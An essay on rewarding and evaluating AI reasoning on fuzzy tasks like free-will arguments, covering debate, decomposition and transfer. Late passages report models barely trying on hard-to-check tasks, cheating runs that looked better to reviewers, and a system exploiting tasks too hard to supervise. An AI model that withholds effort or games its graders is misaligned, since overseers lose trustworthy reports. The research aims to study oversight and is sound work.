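A reference text contains information that the model's own votes lack, but it is only one of many good answers. Suppose the reference essay defends compatibilism with the example of an addict who wishes he didn't want the drug. A plan for an equally good essay with a different example would make the reference less probable and receive a lower reward, as would a plan for a better essay that reached the opposite conclusion.

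Using many references doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 59% of them defend compatibilism and 41% oppose it, and let q be the probability that the model's reasoning gives to a compatibilist conclusion. Considering only the conclusions, the average rewards are:

probability: 0.59q + 0.41(1 − q)

log-probability: 0.59 log q + 0.41 log(1 − q)

The first reward is highest at q = 1, so the model learns to side with the majority. The second is highest at q = 0.59, so the model learns to reproduce the split. Neither reward depends on which side has the better argument.

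### Rewarding the structure of reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, ignore the answer and reward the organisation of the reasoning. Their program splits the reasoning into steps and groups similar steps, such as calculations or checks. It draws a map with a point for each group and a line between two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

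C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often a group's neighbours are also connected to each other, and L is the average number of lines on the shortest route between two groups.

If the reasoning passes through four groups in a row and never returns to an earlier one, C is 0, L is about 1.67 and the reward is 0.375. If it goes from set-up to calculation to checking and back to set-up, each group is connected to the other two, so C and L are both 1 and the reward is 1, the maximum, even if every step is false.

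Structure seems to be related to correctness in mathematics. Choosing the best-structured of 256 generated answers to each problem on the 2025 AIME raised the starting model's accuracy from 23% to 50%.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on 3,294 open-ended requests and tested it on WildBench, where a model judge scores answers to difficult requests from real users. The model's score rose from 29.91 to 40.26 with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a critic, and to 39.01 with GRPO. Training on human-preference data without a reward model gave a score of only 30.34.

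The largest gains were in coding, from 14.72 to 30.05 with PPO, and mathematics, from 16.35 to 27.70. Creative writing improved less, from 51.01 to 57.05. The gains also depended on the judge:

| Judge | Gain with PPO | Gain with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +10.35 | +9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.93 | +5.34 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | +4.36 | +1.82 |

Judges use the scale differently, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable, but all three preferred the trained models to the starting one. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't ask people to assess the answers. On a second test, which adjusts for length, the GRPO version won 27.0% of comparisons, and a model trained to reduce its own uncertainty won 27.6%. The results suggest that structure can be a useful signal, but they don't show that it improves philosophical arguments, and a circular argument can have the same map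 as a sound one.

### Debate as self-play

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different use of a judge in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model give competing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and the winner receives a reward while the loser receives an equal penalty.

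"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person doesn't need to know every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise the facts that hurt the other's case.

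In debate, as in Go, self-play supplies an equal opponent, and every debate can have a winner, so the reward isn't sparse. The reward is useful only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Irving and his co-authors argue that they are, because a liar has to defend every step of an argument, while an honest opponent only has to expose one bad step.

A board game shows how debate could help a judge settle questions too large to check directly. If each position allows 30 moves, the next ten moves can be played in about 590 trillion ways. A judge can't examine them all, but two perfect players will show the judge a single line in which each makes its best moves. In complexity theory terms, a judge who can quickly check a solution can settle problems in NP, whereas perfect debate lets the same judge settle those in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger.

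"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

### Does debate lead judges to the truth?

Later experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 with longer debates between language models that could support their claims with checked quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

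Debate's advantage seems to depend on the debaters having information that the judge lacks. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in 2024. It beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. But it clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results on mathematics, programming and logic were mixed.

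Those experiments mostly used models that hadn't been trained to debate. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model to win debates through self-play, and its judges became more accurate. Training a model to persuade judges without an opponent didn't improve their accuracy. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model for winning debates can help judges reach the truth, though again the questions had known answers in a text. Models have improved greatly since, so the exact figures are out of date.

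A dishonest debater may also build an argument so long that neither side can find the flaw. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability of each. They proved that an honest debater can win without using much more computation than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

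### A debate about free will

Suppose two models debate whether people can be free if earlier events fix every choice. One defends compatibilism, the view that they can. The other brings up an addict who is glad to be addicted. The compatibilist replies that the drug produced this attitude, so it isn't really the addict's own. The opponent answers that something produced everyone's attitudes.

The compatibilist can then distinguish attitudes that respond to reasons from those that don't, and the opponent can reply that earlier events also fix how people respond to reasons. Both can continue indefinitely without making a factual error or an invalid step. The judge in the holiday debate can eventually check how long it takes to get a passport, but the judge here has to decide whether freedom requires people to be the ultimate source of their choices, which restates the original dispute.

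Self-play will therefore reward the side that most judges already favour or, if the judges are evenly split, the more persuasive debater. The same would happen in a debate about Newcomb's problem.

Debate could still improve philosophical work. An opponent has a reason to point out that an essay misquotes Kant or changes the meaning of "free" halfway through, and a judge can confirm both. Debate can also reveal the premise on which the two sides disagree. But once both sides avoid such mistakes, the judge's verdict is no longer a reliable signal of which position is true.

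### Breaking a question into parts

In recursive decomposition, people use AI to split a difficult judgement into easier ones. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes a version called recursive reward modelling. At the first level, people train an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, such as finding a bug and showing where it is. At the second, they use this assistant to judge a harder task, such as writing a whole program. The system trained on that task can then help them judge tasks at the next level.

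Leike reports an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. He acknowledges that people soon need to rely on assistants whose work they can't judge directly, and that it is hard to know when to trust them. A system might even detect that a task is too hard for people to supervise, and exploit this.

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, raise two objections to using debate and decomposition on hard fuzzy tasks. First, some of the smaller questions will still require judgements that experts disagree on. Decomposition remains useful if those questions are easier than the original one, but no one knows how often they are. Second, existing methods cannot satisfactorily combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

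Suppose each of ten papers, taken alone, would lead an undecided reader to think a claim is twice as likely to be true as false. If the papers are independent, the combined odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten repeat the same evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. A judge could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident by treating them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with evidence that an AI system is safe, where this mistake could be disastrous. Papers written by copies of one model may share errors from the same training.

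Debate gives an opponent a strong reason to point out a shared assumption. This can work if the opponent knows about the assumption and the judge can estimate how much it matters, but some dependencies may be unknown to everyone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several lines of research instead of a solution. One is to test whether models can predict sets of related events. Another is to condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can examine closely, and to score those results by how well another model can use them to predict the original conclusions.

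Philosophical arguments have the same problem. If ten thought experiments in favour of compatibilism all rely on the intuition that a person who acts on his own desires is free, the other nine may add little evidence to the first. To work out how much each one adds, a judge would need to know where the intuition comes from and whether to trust it.

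## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to fuzzy ones

Developers who can't score philosophical arguments can still train a model on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and hope that it gets better at philosophy too. They have some reason to expect this, since finding a gap in a proof and finding one in an argument about free will seem to take similar skills.

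Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope in terms of two tasks. The true task is what people want the model to do, and the training proxy is a related task that is easier to score. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If progress on the proxy produced a predictable amount of progress on the true task, no one would have to score the true task.

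Models already write well, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this skill carried over from checkable tasks, because people judge writing fairly reliably and developers can train on those judgements directly.

### Measuring a skill that no one can score

Researchers would normally test whether a skill has carried over by comparing the model's performance on the true task before and after training. If they can't score the true task, they can't measure the change directly, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. They have to rely on judges, who can overstate or understate the change.

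If readers rate a model's essays about free will higher after it trains on mathematics, the essays may be better, or the model may just have learned to sound more convincing.

Real carry-over can also go unnoticed. Suppose the trained model writes the better essay in 80% of comparisons with its earlier version, but the judge picks the better essay only 60% of the time. The trained model then wins

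0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

of the comparisons. It would take about 280 comparisons for the lead over an even split to reach twice its standard error. With a judge who is right 90% of the time, the trained model would win 74%, and about 17 comparisons would be enough. If the judge is guessing, the model wins half the time however much it has improved.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks where someone knows the right answer. Some tasks are hard for a layperson to judge but easy for a specialist, who can then check whether a training method worked. Researchers can also use finished projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Neither option helps much with free will, because specialists disagree about it and no forthcoming result is expected to settle it.

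### Training on mathematics alone

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that control what a model trains on. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics by two methods. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other areas too, while imitating worked solutions often weakened its general abilities. A program could score the answers in those other areas, so the result only covers carry-over between checkable tasks.

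Transfer is unreliable even between checkable tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics with an answer key made a model better at predicting a program's output but not at writing programs.

Adithya Bhaskar, Xi Ye and Danqi Chen report in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) that training on checkable tasks carried over only to a limited extent to open-ended requests such as outlining an essay or planning meals. Models improved more at general conversation when they reasoned before answering and a reward model based on human preferences scored the answer. This suggests that reasoning can help with fuzzy tasks, especially if training rewards it on those tasks. But the reward model has biases, so part of the improvement may reflect those biases rather than better answers.

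All these experiments used fairly small models. Developers train the leading models on a much wider mix of tasks, which they mostly keep secret. Tests of those models show what they can do, but not which part of the training is responsible.

### Choosing experiments

The strongest evidence for carry-over in a leading model concerns research taste, the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured experiment design and interpretation on eight machine-learning tasks. The model being tested described experiments in words, and the same separate coding model carried them out in every run. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

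The main measure is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it needed less than half the experts' computing time. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest this growth may be a by-product of general progress, because AI companies may not yet be training for experimental taste directly. If so, experimental taste, which people often call intuitive, has carried over from other training.

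But the tasks in this test are not very fuzzy. Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to verify, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also worked with the score visible, so the comparison is unfair to the models.

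Without the score, both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Machine-learning researchers can often replace a missing score by building a test set, but philosophers can't, because collecting more essays about free will doesn't show which of them are right.

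The models also found few new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and every component in them already existed in the literature. But the same was true of the experts' solutions, so the test may not have required new ideas.

### Research decisions and office work

Other tests from 2026 come closer to fuzzy work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents records from real biology projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026.

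*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares models' ideas in political economy with a leading political scientist's published work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. An earlier round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

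| Test | Size | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | 92 pairs of proposals | experienced researchers' preferences | best model 60%, researchers 77% |
| Reilly and colleagues | 20 decisions | 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's decision | best two agents met about 41% of criteria |
| *IdeaTaste* | over 90,000 proposals from six models | work published the next year | similar broad directions, far behind on concrete approaches |
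| Hall and Myers | – | one political scientist's published work | newest models designed better studies but mostly didn't pick better questions |
| Hong | six models | what Epoch AI expects of employees | no model met the standard |

Hong's test gives the clearest evidence against full carry-over. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, yet neither met the standard for employees. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fall short at less tidy work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the earlier round, with an average score of 65%. The tests can't show how much of the shortfall comes from fuzziness, since the tasks also require models to gather context and use tools.

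Most of these standards are also debatable. A laboratory may have made a poor decision, and an excellent proposal scores badly in *IdeaTaste* if no one published anything like it, so a low score can mean either bad judgement or just different judgement.

### What benchmarks leave out

Fuzzy tasks are expensive to grade, so researchers tend to leave them out of benchmarks. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason models' benchmark scores have risen faster than their effect on the economy.

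Suppose half the tasks in a job are easy to grade and half are fuzzy, and a model succeeds at 90% of the easily graded tasks and 40% of the fuzzy ones. It can do 65% of the job, but it will score 85% on a benchmark where nine-tenths of the tasks are easy to grade. The gap between benchmark score and job performance probably grows with the length of the task, because long projects contain more unclear goals and more decisions that no test covers. Easily graded tasks also make good training environments, so a benchmark tends to include the kind of task that models have practised most.

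One way to include more fuzzy tasks in training is to take them from work people are already doing. For example, an engineer saves a copy of a project and a rough statement of the goal, does the work, and then gives the saved copy to a model. Having just solved the problem, the engineer can judge the model's version quickly, perhaps in under 5% of the time the work took. This doesn't help when the person who did the work can't tell whether it was good.

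Even a test that uses expert judges can leave out the hard cases. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers first scored the proposals alone, and their estimated agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% after they discussed disagreements in pairs and only judgements made with strong confidence were kept. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77%. This makes the final test more reliable, but it provides little evidence about choices between proposals of similar quality.

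### Where experts on Newcomb's problem agree

Anyone testing philosophical reasoning must also choose between questions with reliable answers and disputed ones. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some ask what a given theory recommends or what follows from the description of a case. Experts can agree on these answers even if they disagree about whether to take one box or both. Others ask which choice the model favours, and these have no agreed answer.

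More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends taking one box. This doesn't show that one-boxing is right, because the models may have absorbed the view from their training text. The original scores are out of date because models have improved greatly since, but a higher score on the questions with agreed answers still wouldn't settle the dispute.

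williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, considers current models relatively weak at philosophy-like reasoning, and thinks this weakness is almost independent of their overall abilities. If that is right, general training has carried over poorly to philosophy. The essay argues that developers should not try to fix this, because the weakness helps keep models from scheming against people. Its view of what models can do is a judgement rather than a measurement, and an opponent could fairly ask who graded the philosophy.

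### Missing ability, unused ability or poor grading

A model may score low on a fuzzy task because it lacks the ability, because it has the ability but doesn't use it, or because the graders can't recognise good work. Each cause needs a different remedy, but a low score is consistent with all three.

Hints can help show whether an agent lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it. Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and that one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. But a hint such as "consider whether the sample was contaminated" also directs the agent's attention to what matters. If the skill in question is noticing what matters, an agent that succeeds with the hint may still lack it.

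Changing how the researchers ask can help too. In Baig and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing would usually do. The researchers found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers the question. Models that make this mistake may still be able to apply the right standard, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

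Redwood Research describes models that seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. When asked whether they had finished all of a long task, the models often replied immediately that they hadn't, which suggests that the problem was partly a failure to use abilities they had. The evidence is one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models may behave differently. The researcher expected most of these problems to shrink within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree.

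Poor grading can hide both success and failure. Redwood Research reports that one model's ratings of another's work sometimes had surprisingly little to do with real progress, because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. Training a model against such reviewers could also teach it to withhold effort they don't notice, leaving some of its ability unused.

For an essay about free will, none of these tests works well. Researchers can't give a hint toward the right answer if they don't know it, and if a new prompt produces essays that readers like more, the new essays may just be more persuasive.

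### Can researchers work around the problem?

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks but doesn't think automated alignment research has to wait for more. Researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas. In others, they could write a rubric, train a model against it, and revise the rubric until it is hard to exploit. They could also let models try many ideas, including ones a person with good taste would reject, then keep the interesting findings and have models replicate them many times. Leike adds that decisions about taste take up only a small part of his team's time.

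Even small amounts of time can matter a great deal, because a poor choice of direction can waste months of well-executed work. Replication, though, is a strength of this plan, because a lucky experimental result is unlikely to recur.

One reader objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same mistake and then approve it in each other's work. The reader also argued that research requires fuzzy judgements throughout. Even writing code for an experiment involves deciding what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, so there is no separate "taste" stage for a person to check.

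Leike replied that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can correct shared errors they notice. He thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much, but he agreed that getting better work out of models on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points.

Leike's workarounds suit experimental research better than philosophy, because an experiment can show that every copy of a model is wrong. If 100 copies all conclude that free will is compatible with determinism, running another 100 will show how consistent the model is, but not whether all the copies are making the same mistake.
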